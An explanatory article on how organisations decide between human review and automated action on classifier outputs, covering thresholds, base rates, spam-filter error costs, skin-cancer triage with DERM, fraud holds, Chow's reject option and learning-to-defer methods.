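# Human review versus automated action on AI classifier outputs: error costs and trust boundaries

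## Scores, thresholds and what happens next

A classifier is a system that assigns cases to categories, usually by giving each case a numerical score. Email providers use classifiers to detect spam, banks to screen card payments, hospitals to analyse scans, and social media companies to find posts that may break their rules. Once a case is classified, a member of staff may review it, software may block the payment or delete the post without human review, or the case may go into an archive that no one reads. Every classifier gets some cases wrong, and the harm from an error depends heavily on which of these happens next. Organisations therefore have to decide when software can act on a classifier's output and when a person should look first.

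### From a score to a label

A classifier's targets are the cases it is meant to find, such as cancers, frauds or spam. Most classifiers first give each case a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cases that look more like targets. Someone then picks a threshold score, and only cases above it get marked.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, separates the problem of estimating a probability from the problem of deciding what to do about it. Estimating the chance of rain, for example, is a different problem from deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library marks a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, but that number is arbitrary, and in the manual's insurance example the best threshold is around 0.02. Changing the threshold changes the labels but not the scores.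 Doctors looking for tumours would also want a threshold well below 0.5, since they would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer.

A threshold can also be set to match the number of cases the staff can handle. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, in photographs of the retina. Doctors grade the disease from 1 to 5, and patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. The network gave each photograph a probability for each grade. The researchers added the probabilities for grades 3 to 5 to get a single score, ranked the photographs by it, and set the threshold so that the algorithm referred as many patients as the doctors had, which meant the clinics could cope with the referrals. Only the order of the scores mattered, so they did not have to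 be accurate as probabilities.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 100,000 cases, of which 1% are targets. This share is called the base rate. The classifier marks 95% of the targets and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless cases.

| | Targets | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Unmarked | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

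The 1,980 harmless cases that the classifier marked are false positives, or false alarms, and the 50 targets it did not mark are false negatives, or misses. Recall is the share of all targets that the classifier marks, here 950 out of 1,000. Medical writers call it sensitivity and pair it with specificity, the share of harmless cases that the classifier leaves unmarked, here 98%.

Recall and specificity measure how often the classifier correctly labels cases whose true status is known. Someone reviewing a marked case knows only the label and needs to know how likely it is to be right. Precision measures this as the share of marked cases that really are targets. Here it is 950 out of 2,930, or about 32%, so about two in three marks are wrong even though the classifier has 95% recall and 98% specificity. The matching figure for unmarked cases is the false omission rate, the share that are in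 fact targets. Here it is 50 out of 97,070, about 0.05%, or roughly one case in 1,900.

Precision comes out so low because harmless cases outnumber targets 99 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group is still a lot of cases. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless cases wrongly marked, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises from 1% to 10% and the classifier stays the same, precision rises from 32% to 84%. A buyer therefore needs to know the base rate, as well as a product's recall and specificity, to judge how far to trust its flags. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. At the 1% base rate, the classifier in the example is right in 98% of cases, while a program that never flagged anything would be right in 99%.

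The same arithmetic applies to real screening programmes. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a study of 1,051 diabetes patients, software marked 271 as suspected cases. Only 25 patients had disease serious enough for referral. The software caught all 25, though with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 86%. Fewer than one in ten of the patients it marked needed referral.

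### Where an output can lead

None of these measures includes what happens to a case afterwards. Some products specify the next step. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that American regulators approved in 2018, gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that its sensitivity in a trial was 87.3%, so about one in eight patients with the disease would be told to screen again in a year instead of being referred. With most classifiers, the organisation that installs the system chooses the next step, and it has four main options.

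The mark can prompt a review, so that a person sees the case before anything consequential happens. In the running example, the reviewer gets 2,930 cases and has to read about three to find one target. Each of the 1,980 false alarms takes some reading time and may cause a delay for the person concerned, but a competent reviewer dismisses most of them. The reviewer never sees the 50 misses, so reviewing marked cases protects people from false alarms but does nothing about misses.

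The mark can trigger an automatic action, meaning a consequence that follows with no person deciding on the case. Suppose the software freezes every bank account it marks. Then 1,980 innocent customers cannot pay their rent, and the customer is probably the first person to learn of the mistake. A false alarm that took a reviewer a few minutes now harms a customer, so any calculation should weight the two differently. The 50 misses are unchanged, and those fraudsters are still spending.

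A non-prompting filter is a classifier that closes, clears or discards cases without showing them to anyone. It usually handles the unmarked cases this way, all 97,070 of them, including the 50 misses, which nothing in the file distinguishes from the rest. This is easy to overlook, because an organisation can truthfully promise that a person reviews every marked case while the other 97% of cases get no review. How much the 50 misses matter depends partly on what happened before the filter was introduced. If staff used to read every case, the filter has removed a chance to catch them, but if nobody read them, they are no worse off. A filter can instead discard the marked cases. An email system that deletes whatever it marks as spam destroys 1,980 legitimate messages unseen, while the 50 spam messages it missed reach the inbox and take their readers a second each.

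Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated the usual kind of filter, in which people review only what a classifier flags. They took 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had already read, and calculated the results if the specialists had seen only the images flagged by software from VUNO, a Korean company with ties to the study. For diabetic retinopathy, that left the specialists 7% to 8% of the images, and average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. Some loss is almost inevitable with this design, because both the classifier and the specialist have to catch a diseased eye, and the pair can never find a case that the specialist alone would have missed. A shorter queue might make specialists more careful, but a simulation that reuses old readings cannot measure that. A more cautious threshold recovered most of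 the loss and raised the specialists' share of the images to only 8% or 9%.

Finally, the output can advise someone who is already looking at the case. That reader sees all 100,000 cases, marked or not, and so may still catch the 50 misses and overrule the false alarms, provided they don't rely too much on the mark. This takes 100,000 readings, while reviewing only the marked cases takes 2,930. Moleanalyzer pro, which analyses pigmented skin lesions, is one such tool, giving a doctor additional information for deciding whether to take a biopsy. For that reason, a committee of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, left it out of an assessment of triage software, according to NICE's *The technologies*.

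### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The paper aims to provide an objective basis for deciding which of these to automate, and how far. A classifier on its own automates only the analysis. Once an organisation attaches an action to the threshold, it has also automated choosing the action and carrying it out.

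A ten-point scale describes the degree of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts without involving people. Advice to a reader belongs at level 4 or below, a prompting output at level 5, and automatic action at level 7 or above. A filter that closes cases unseen falls between levels 8 and 10, depending on whether it keeps a log that anyone can consult.

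A person can stop the action at both level 5 and level 6, but at level 5 the software needs approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless someone objects. This difference matters when staff don't have time to review every case. Suppose they can read only 1,000 of the 2,930 marked cases, chosen at random, and they judge every one correctly. At level 5, the software acts on no harmless cases, but about 630 targets are left in the queue. At level 6, it acts on all 950 targets, but also on about 1,300 harmless cases that nobody has read.

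Critics complain that a one-dimensional scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, when a system might offer more of both. The scale is also difficult to apply to classifiers because a single system can operate at more than one level.

### One classifier on two routes

Two thresholds divide scores into three ranges, which an organisation can handle differently. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a scheme in which software rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and people decide the cases in between. The middle range is called the review band, and passing a case to a person is called deferral. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers make no mistakes, so all the false negatives come from the bottom range and all the false positives from the top. Dividing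 cases between people and software can still reduce errors when reviewers do make mistakes. Raghu and colleagues found that, on retinal photographs, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, while the best division of the photographs between them had an error rate of about 3.5%.

A harder case is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which the British health service uses to assess photographs of suspicious skin lesions. Family doctors refer patients to an urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, where traditionally a dermatologist saw everyone face to face. If DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. If it labels the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and some advice on what to watch for. Whether DERM is "automated" therefore depends on the output, because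 it prompts human review of positive results but filters out negative ones without it.

NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, and that DERM had a sensitivity of 97% in the company's data from working clinics. Its specificity is much less certain. Published studies range from 45% to 73%, and the company's own economic model assumed 42%. Out of 10,000 lesions, about 600 would be cancers. At the lowest specificity, 42%, DERM would refer 582 cancers and about 5,450 harmless lesions to dermatologists, and discharge 18 cancers and about 3,950 harmless lesions. At 73%, it would discharge the same 18 cancers and nearly 6,900 harmless lesions.

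Clinics can also run DERM with a second read, in which a health professional checks the cases DERM labels benign before the patients are discharged. This costs an extra £8.20 per referral if the health service's own staff do it. NICE heard that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read might raise it to around 98%, which in the example would cut the missed cancers from 30 to 12. But at two hospital trusts the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed, which sent much of the work the software was supposed to save back to dermatologists. Hardly any of those lesions can have been cancers, given how few DERM misses, although some of the patients may have needed a dermatologist for another reason.

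NICE's *Recommendations* allow clinics to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and NICE kept those terms when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises clinics to consider starting with a second read by a human and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the system. Patients with black or brown skin are to have a second read throughout the three years, because the studies included so few of them. At a clinic that uses DERM autonomously, patients with the same benign label can therefore be either discharged or referred for human review, depending on their skin colour.

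## Why the same error costs more when no one checks it

When DERM labels a cancer benign, a clinic that uses a second read may still catch the mistake, while a clinic without one sends the patient home. It would be hard to calculate how much worse the unchecked error is in medicine. It is easier with email, where most mistakes waste a few seconds or lose a message, and a group of researchers in Athens assigned numerical values to the difference in 2000 and 2001.

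### Deleted, returned or flagged

Spam that gets past a filter takes the recipient a moment to delete. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) uses that moment as its unit for comparing errors. The paper defines λ (lambda) as the number of missed spams that would be as bad as one wrongly blocked message, and sets its value according to what the mail system does with blocked messages.

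If the system deleted messages it flagged as spam, λ was 999, because most users would find it unacceptable to lose a legitimate message. If it returned them and asked the sender to try again at a private, unfiltered address, λ fell to 9. The request could include a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to keep out spammers' software. No message disappears this way, but resending one takes the sender more work than deleting a spam message takes the recipient.

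The lowest value, λ = 1, treats the two mistakes as equally bad. In the original paper, it applies to the same resend request when the recipient does not care about the inconvenience to the sender. The follow-up papers, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) and *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* (Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2001), use it for a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox.

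Each value of λ implies a threshold. Suppose a message has probability *p* of being spam. Blocking it costs λ if it turns out to be legitimate, so the expected cost is λ(1 − *p*). Delivering it costs 1 if it turns out to be spam, so the expected cost is *p*. Blocking is cheaper when λ(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which means when *p* is above

*t* = λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is therefore 0.5 for flagging, 0.9 for returning and 0.999 for deleting. These values follow from a general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, whatever the table of costs. λ can also be below 1. In a lending example from scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, mistaking a bad borrower for a good one costs five times as much as the opposite mistake. λ is then 0.2, so the lender should turn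 down anyone with more than a one in six chance of being a bad borrower.

The figure of 999 is less precise than it looks. It was derived from the 99.9% threshold that Sahami, Dumais and colleagues used in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), and nobody had asked users how many spam messages they would accept to avoid losing one real message. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that 1, 9 and 999 nevertheless became standard values in spam research, though their order is much easier to defend than their size. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett called the field's handling of error costs ad hoc and argued that only the end user knows what those costs are.

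### Two messages out of 2,412

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The filter estimated the probability that a message was spam from its words, treating each word as separate evidence. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the messages and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every message was tested once.

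They scored the results with a total cost ratio, which divides the cost of having no filter by the cost of the filter's mistakes:

total cost ratio = *N* / (λ*F* + *M*),

where *N* is the number of spams, *F* the number of legitimate messages blocked and *M* the number of spams missed. Above 1, the filter is worth having. Below 1, the user would be better off deleting all the spam by hand.

With the best settings for each case, the filter scored 5.66 at λ = 1 and 3.94 at λ = 9. At λ = 999, one version caught 74% of the spam with a precision of 99.43%, which sounds excellent, and scored 0.23. The percentages imply that it caught 355 spams, missed 126 and blocked about two legitimate messages. Keeping those errors fixed and changing only what happens to a blocked message gives these results:

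| Blocked messages are | λ | Cost of the filter's errors | Cost with no filter | Total cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 128 | 481 | 3.76 |
| Returned to sender | 9 | 144 | 481 | 3.34 |
| Deleted | 999 | 2,124 | 481 | 0.23 |

Two messages account for 1,998 of the 2,124 units in the last row. A filter that deletes breaks even with no filter at a λ of about 177, so a user who thinks 999 is far too high could cut it by three quarters and still be better off without the filter.

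Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 didn't help this version of the filter, which still blocked about two legitimate messages and let another 15 spams through. The formula for *t* gives the best threshold only if the probabilities are accurate, and a filter that treats related words as independent evidence tends to be overconfident. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham wrote that the choice of threshold hardly mattered for his own filter, because so few messages scored in the middle of the range.

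Deletion was worthwhile in one setting, where the filter used 300 words as evidence and merged different forms of each word. It caught about 63% of the spam, blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages and scored 2.86. A single wrongly deleted message would have cut that score to about 0.4. Even with no errors in 2,412 messages, the true error rate could be as high as one in 800, and at λ = 999 this filter would need to lose fewer than one legitimate message in about 8,000 to be worth using. The researchers doubted that anyone could pick out the right setting in practice, and concluded that a filter that deletes messages needs additional safeguards.

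Their other experiments mostly support the same conclusion. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) used legitimate messages from one researcher's mailbox, and its best score at λ = 999 was 0.15, despite a precision of 98.8%. A filter that compared each message with many similar past messages and blocked only the most blatant spam did better. It lost no legitimate mail and scored 1.18, but it caught just 16% of the spam.

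A single λ also gives every legitimate message the same value. When Sahami and colleagues tried their filter on a week of one user's mail, it marked three of 177 legitimate messages as junk. At λ = 999, that would be a dismal result. But one of the three was spam that someone had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories the user didn't much care about, so the errors did almost no harm. The researchers could find this out only because the messages still existed. If the filter had deleted them, no one could have told whether they were unimportant messages or job offers.

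### What makes an error expensive

Lambda combines several costs into one number, but those costs don't always rise and fall together. Two faults in Microsoft's email services in 2026 help distinguish them.

In February, a new rule for spotting malicious links quarantined legitimate messages for a week. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the company then released them to their recipients. In November, a faulty update to the spam rules made Outlook.com and Hotmail reject some legitimate mail. Heaton (2026) explains in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* that the rejected messages came from business domains that lacked a DMARC record. Microsoft had no copies to release, so the senders had to send everything again. The quarantine was easier to undo, but releasing a message doesn't undo the harm caused by the delay, such as a missed interview when the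 invitation arrives too late.

That harm grows with the time it takes someone to notice. In November the senders at least got a bounce message, though Heaton describes it as full of acronyms and easy to mistake for a glitch. The recipients got nothing, and Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* advised anyone expecting an important message to ask the sender, since searching the spam folder would be pointless. Deletion is worse because neither the sender nor the recipient has any sign that something went wrong, and a spam folder that nobody opens has much the same effect.

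The value of λ also depends on whose losses are counted. The original spam paper lowers λ from 9 to 1 for the resend request by ignoring the sender's effort, although the sender has as much work to do as before. Any organisation that counts only its own losses will make this mistake on a larger scale. If a company wrongly bans someone's account, it loses one customer, but the customer may lose years of messages and photographs. Leaving out other people's losses makes λ too small, and so the threshold too low.

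An error also does more harm if other systems act on it. Cyber Security News reported a fault in which Microsoft's anti-spam software wrongly marked some web links as malicious. Users could not open the links in their email or in Microsoft's chat program, Teams. Administrators received false alerts about dangerous clicks, and some messages went into quarantine. The people affected could not see that wrong labels had caused the disruption. A person who checked the labels first could have prevented all of these problems.

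Finally, a single fault can affect many cases, because a bad rule makes the same error for everyone it applies to until someone withdraws it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists several such incidents, including a machine learning model that flagged messages from Gmail as spam in May 2025. The total cost ratio adds up errors one at a time, which is reasonable when they are scattered at random, but a low average error rate over a year can hide a weekend with a great many errors. Human reviewers might become suspicious at the tenth similar message from a respectable company, although they can also repeat a mistake if their instructions are bad. An automated fault can be faster to correct, since Microsoft could stop the November fault for everyone by withdrawing one update instead of retraining a few hundred reviewers.

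### What review costs

Having a person check everything has drawbacks too, and the spam studies leave most of them out.

Labour is the most obvious cost. The ratio of 3.76 for flagging was calculated as if a caught spam took none of the user's time, but the user has to look through the flagged messages to rescue the two legitimate ones. Suppose that glancing at a flagged message takes as long as deleting a spam from the inbox. The filter flags 357 messages and misses 126 spams, so the user has to deal with 483 items, compared with 481 without a filter, and saves no time. If gathering the suspected spam in one folder lets the user skim it five times as fast, the work drops to the equivalent of about 197 items and the filter is worth having again. Fawcett cites a similar complaint from the technical head of a mail-filtering company, who said that if a filter catches even a little legitimate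 mail, people start going through the spam folder, which defeats its purpose.

This may be why a provider would want very few false positives even when users can retrieve the messages. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* that Gmail had deliberately tuned its filter that way. At the time, 0.05% of good messages went to the spam folder and 0.1% of spam reached the inbox.

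Paid reviewers spend more time on checking. At five minutes a case, the 2,930 marked cases in the earlier example would take about 244 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. If the reviewers dismissed all 1,980 false alarms, that would average between seven and eight minutes of review time per false alarm dismissed. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid freezing an innocent customer's bank account, but far too much to keep a newsletter out of the wrong folder.

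Review can also invade privacy. People lose no privacy by checking their own spam folders, but a company that pays staff to read flagged messages is showing private correspondence to strangers. In the earlier example, two thirds of the flagged cases are harmless, so most of the people whose messages the staff read would have done nothing wrong. Androutsopoulos and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they published the personal mail they had used in their tests. They replaced every word with a number, which protected the senders and recipients but would make the messages useless to a human reviewer. Some people would probably prefer an occasional mistake by software to having a stranger read their mail, particularly if the mistake is easy to reverse.

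Reviewers may also have to look at material nobody would choose to see. Sahami and colleagues pointed out that pornographic spam does more than waste its recipients' time. Graham, a programmer, read thousands of spams over six months while building his filter and found it "really kind of demoralizing", though most of them were advertising. For staff who review violent or abusive images, the harm from exposure could easily outweigh the expense of their wages. A more precise classifier saves reviewers time on harmless cases but doesn't remove this problem, because a larger share of what they see is harmful.

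### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Reviewers take time to reach a case, and the system has to do something with it in the meantime. It can usually hold a suspicious email for an hour without much harm. But with a card payment, as Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* describes, the bank has to accept or reject the transaction before it can know whether it was fraudulent.

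Suppose a classifier gives a £2,000 transfer a 30% chance of being fraud, no reviewer is free for an hour, and the money will be unrecoverable within minutes. If the bank lets the transfer go ahead, its expected loss is 30% of £2,000, or £600. If it holds the transfer, there is a 70% chance that it is delaying an honest customer. If an hour's delay costs £20, the expected cost of holding is £14. The reviewer's time costs the same either way. So the bank should hold the transfer automatically and have a person review it afterwards.

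In the spam studies' terms, λ is £20 divided by £2,000, or 0.01, so the threshold for a hold is about 1%. Here, letting a fraudulent transfer through is the unchecked error that costs most. The low threshold depends heavily on the hold being short. If the automatic response were to freeze the customer's whole account for a week, which might cost an honest customer £500, λ would be 0.25 and the threshold 20%. A transfer with a 15% chance of being fraud would then justify a hold but not a freeze.

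Even a hold can cause serious harm. At a threshold of 1%, for each fraud the bank stops, up to 99 honest customers may have to wait, and one of them may be about to miss the deadline for buying a house. The £20 has to be a fair average that includes such customers. A bank can reduce this cost by asking the cardholder to confirm the payment, because the cardholder can respond faster than bank staff and is the person most likely to know whether the payment is genuine.

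The same reasoning applies to an account takeover in progress. A thief who breaks into an email account can change the password and read private messages long before a reviewer opens the case, so it makes sense for software to lock the account at once, if the owner has a reliable way back in.

When someone who has lost access to an account asks for it back, the provider has to make a separate decision about whether this is the owner or an impostor. Bursztein considers letting a hacker in unacceptable, so the classifier should err towards refusing, even though it will turn away some real owners. When the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure, he suggests leaving the final decision to a person. The account stays locked during the review, which protects it from a thief but keeps a real owner out of their email for as long as the review takes.

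## Calculating when to act, when to clear and when to ask a person

Bursztein's advice on account recovery was to bring in a person when the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure. An organisation can use a method from the 1950s to calculate how high the stakes and how unsure the classifier must be to justify a review, based on the cost of each kind of error, the price of a review and the reviewer's own error rate.

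### The reject option

Early machines for reading print struggled with characters that were badly printed or distorted by noise in the equipment. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) set a cost for the consequences of each decision in advance and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected cost. The machine could also reject a character instead of guessing. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more.

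With two categories and a cost of 1 for either error, as in the spam calculation with λ = 1, marking a case with probability *p* of being a target costs 1 − *p* on average, and clearing it costs *p*. If rejecting a case costs *c*, the average cost is lowest when the system marks cases with *p* above 1 − *c*, clears those with *p* below *c*, and rejects those in between. With *c* = 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.8 and 0.2. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which range *p* falls in, so the system treats cases at 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. If *c* is 0.5 or more, rejecting never lowers the average cost, because either marking or clearing costs at most 0.5 on average.

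This version treats both errors as equally bad and assigns a fixed penalty to rejection. In practice, a rejected case usually goes to a reviewer, who may misjudge it.

### Comparing three costs

Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless case, C_FN the cost of clearing a target, C_rev the cost of one review, and *a* the reviewer's accuracy, meaning the share of reviewed cases that the person decides correctly. The expected costs for a case with probability *p* are:

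| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*) × C_FP |
| Clear | *p* × C_FN |
| Review | C_rev + (1 − *a*) × (*p* × C_FN + (1 − *p*) × C_FP) |

The organisation should make the choice with the lowest cost. The last line adds the cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. It assumes that the organisation follows the reviewer's decision, and that the reviewer is equally accurate on targets and harmless cases. Like the spam thresholds, the cutoffs are only as good as the probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, separate thresholds for each category can do better than Chow's rule when the probabilities contain errors, as they did on remote-sensing images.

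Suppose a bank can hold suspicious payments, and that a review costs 1 unit, holding up an honest customer's payment costs 3 and missing a fraud costs 100. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies these proportions to river temperatures and calls them illustrative. The table shows the resulting cutoffs, along with those for a more drastic action that costs 300 when it is wrong.

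| Cost of a false positive | Reviewer | Clear below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 3 | Always right | 0.01 | 0.667 |
| 3 | Right 90% of the time | 0.014 | 0.134 |
| 300 | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300 | Always right | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 300 | Right 90% of the time | 0.26 | 0.96 |

If the reviewer is always right, a review costs 1 whether the payment is honest or fraudulent. The expected cost of clearing a payment is 100*p*, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 0.01, so the review band starts there. The expected cost of holding it is 3(1 − *p*), which falls below 1 when *p* is above 0.667, so the band ends there. Just above that point, about a third of the customers whose payments the bank holds are honest, but checking every payment would cost more than the delays it prevented.

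With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the band shrinks to between 0.014 and 0.134. If a payment has a 30% chance of being fraud, holding it costs 2.1 and reviewing it costs 4.2, mainly because the reviewer would let one fraud in ten through, at a cost of 100 each. Even if the reviewer decides the payment is honest, the chance of fraud falls only to about 4.5%, given the reviewer's error rate. That is still above 2.9%, the level at which the bank should hold a payment when no further review is available. The bank should therefore hold this payment whatever the reviewer thinks, and has no reason to ask. A review is worth paying for only if the answer could change what happens to the case, and would do so often enough to cover the fee.

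Reviews are most valuable where acting and clearing have the same expected loss, which here is at 2.9%. Even there, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right more than 67% of the time, so a less accurate reviewer isn't worth asking about any case.

### When the action cannot be undone

Now suppose the bank permanently closes the account instead of holding the payment, and wrongly closing one costs 300. With the 90% reviewer, the review band runs from 0.26 to 0.96. It makes sense to require a probability of 96% before the software closes an account by itself, when 13% was enough for a hold.

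The change at the lower end is more surprising. The bank used to send a payment with a 10% chance of being fraud to a reviewer, but it clears the payment unread now that the reviewer can do serious harm. Among 100 such payments, 10 are frauds, and clearing all 100 costs 1,000. A reviewer would catch nine of the frauds but also close nine honest customers' accounts, for a total cost of 2,900 including the reviewer's time.

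The bank has better options than leaving these payments unread. It could require two reviewers to agree before it closes an account. If their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly close only one honest account in 100, but they would let 19% of frauds through. The review band would then start at about 0.06 instead of 0.26, even if each case cost twice as much to review. The bank could also let reviewers hold a payment when they are suspicious but unsure, so that a mistake does less damage.

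### Choosing cases for a limited staff

These cutoffs assume that the bank can buy as many reviews as it wants. If it can't, Yu and colleagues prove that it should rank cases by how much a review would save compared with the better automatic choice, and work down the list until the staff run out of time or the saving reaches zero. With a hold as the action, five payments might look like this:

| Chance of fraud | Better automatic choice | Its cost | Saving, perfect reviewer | Saving, 90% reviewer |
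|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Clear | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| 2% | Clear | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 5% | Hold | 2.85 | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| 30% | Hold | 2.10 | 1.10 | −2.11 |
| 50% | Hold | 1.50 | 0.50 | −4.65 |

A perfect reviewer with time for two payments should review the ones at 5% and 30%. The 90% reviewer should review only those at 5% and 2%. Neither should start with the payment at 50%, even though its classification is the least certain. Muric and Minton show that reviewing the cases closest to 50% is best when the aim is to maximize correct decisions, which treats both kinds of error as equally costly.

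Each extra reviewer helps less, because earlier reviewers take the cases where review helps most. Under Chow's original rule, a case at the edge of the review band has a probability *c* of being decided wrongly if nobody checks it. At *c* = 0.2, staff read five of these cases on average to prevent one error, and at *c* = 0.01 they read a hundred. As Chow showed, this is also why the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, provided the probabilities are right.

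Muric and Minton found the same pattern when they simulated 10,000 cases whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Precision rose quickly with a little review, while recall improved more gradually. They also calculated an F1 above 0.985 for a real system that matches database records, with fewer than 3% of the pairs reviewed. But they had no correct answers for those pairs and derived the figure from the system's scores, so it is a forecast that depends on those scores being accurate.

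A tight review budget has the same effect as a higher review cost. If the bank has only enough staff to review payments where a perfect review saves at least 1 unit after its own cost, it should act as if each review costs 2 units, which narrows the review band from 0.01–0.667 to 0.02–0.333.

### What a queue does to the rule

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. They argue that fixed cutoffs waste the reviewers' time. On a busy day, too many posts fall into the review band and the queue grows, while on a quiet day reviewers run out of borderline posts even though the software is misjudging others that they could have checked.

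Lykouris and Weng propose an alternative in which the software sends a new post to review only if the expected harm from relying on its own decision is larger than the delay that another review would cause. It counts the harm for as long as people go on viewing the post, and estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. Assuming that reviewers are always right, Lykouris and Weng prove that the average loss under this method grows no faster than the square root of the time a post stays in circulation, while with only software or only people it can grow in direct proportion to that time.

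Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculated how the cutoff moves as a queue builds up. In their setup, a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to experts who never make mistakes. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for consulting an expert, and 0.03 for each round a question spends in the queue. Without a queue, the system should send the experts any question that the model has more than a 25% chance of getting wrong.

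In the main tests, however, the experts had only a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. A question that joins an empty queue therefore carries a penalty of about 0.31, and one that joins behind seven others carries a penalty of about 0.91, without counting the delay to later questions. With seven questions waiting, sending an eighth to the experts makes sense only if the model is at least 91% likely to be wrong. The true cutoff is higher because the new question also delays later ones.

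The researchers tested this on two sets of maths problems and a set of medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and the system used the share of answers that agreed as a measure of confidence. It then learned from the experts how far to trust that measure. On the medical questions, agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. The larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. A method that trusted the agreement score without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost on these questions as the best learning method, though it was competitive on the maths problems. Taking the queue into account generally helped a great deal when the experts were slow, and made no difference when they answered immediately.

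A system like this gets feedback only on the questions it sends to the experts. If the model happens to do well at first, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy, stop sending questions, and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so that the system sends more questions to the experts while it has little evidence.

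*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method. The system represents questions as points in space and answers a new one only if it lies within the region spanned by earlier questions that an expert answered the same way. It never makes a mistake if the true categories have suitably simple shapes. In tests on real questions, a version that guessed more freely did better overall because it called the experts less often.

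### Sending cases where people do better

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and they may struggle with the same cases as the classifier. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of melanomas without pigment. A classifier may be very unsure about them, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the classifier should make the decision.

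Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer. They train both the classifier and the rule that decides which cases go to a reviewer. The training minimises the combined errors of the classifier on the cases it keeps and the reviewer on the rest. Chow's reject option is the special case in which the reviewer has the same expected loss on every case.

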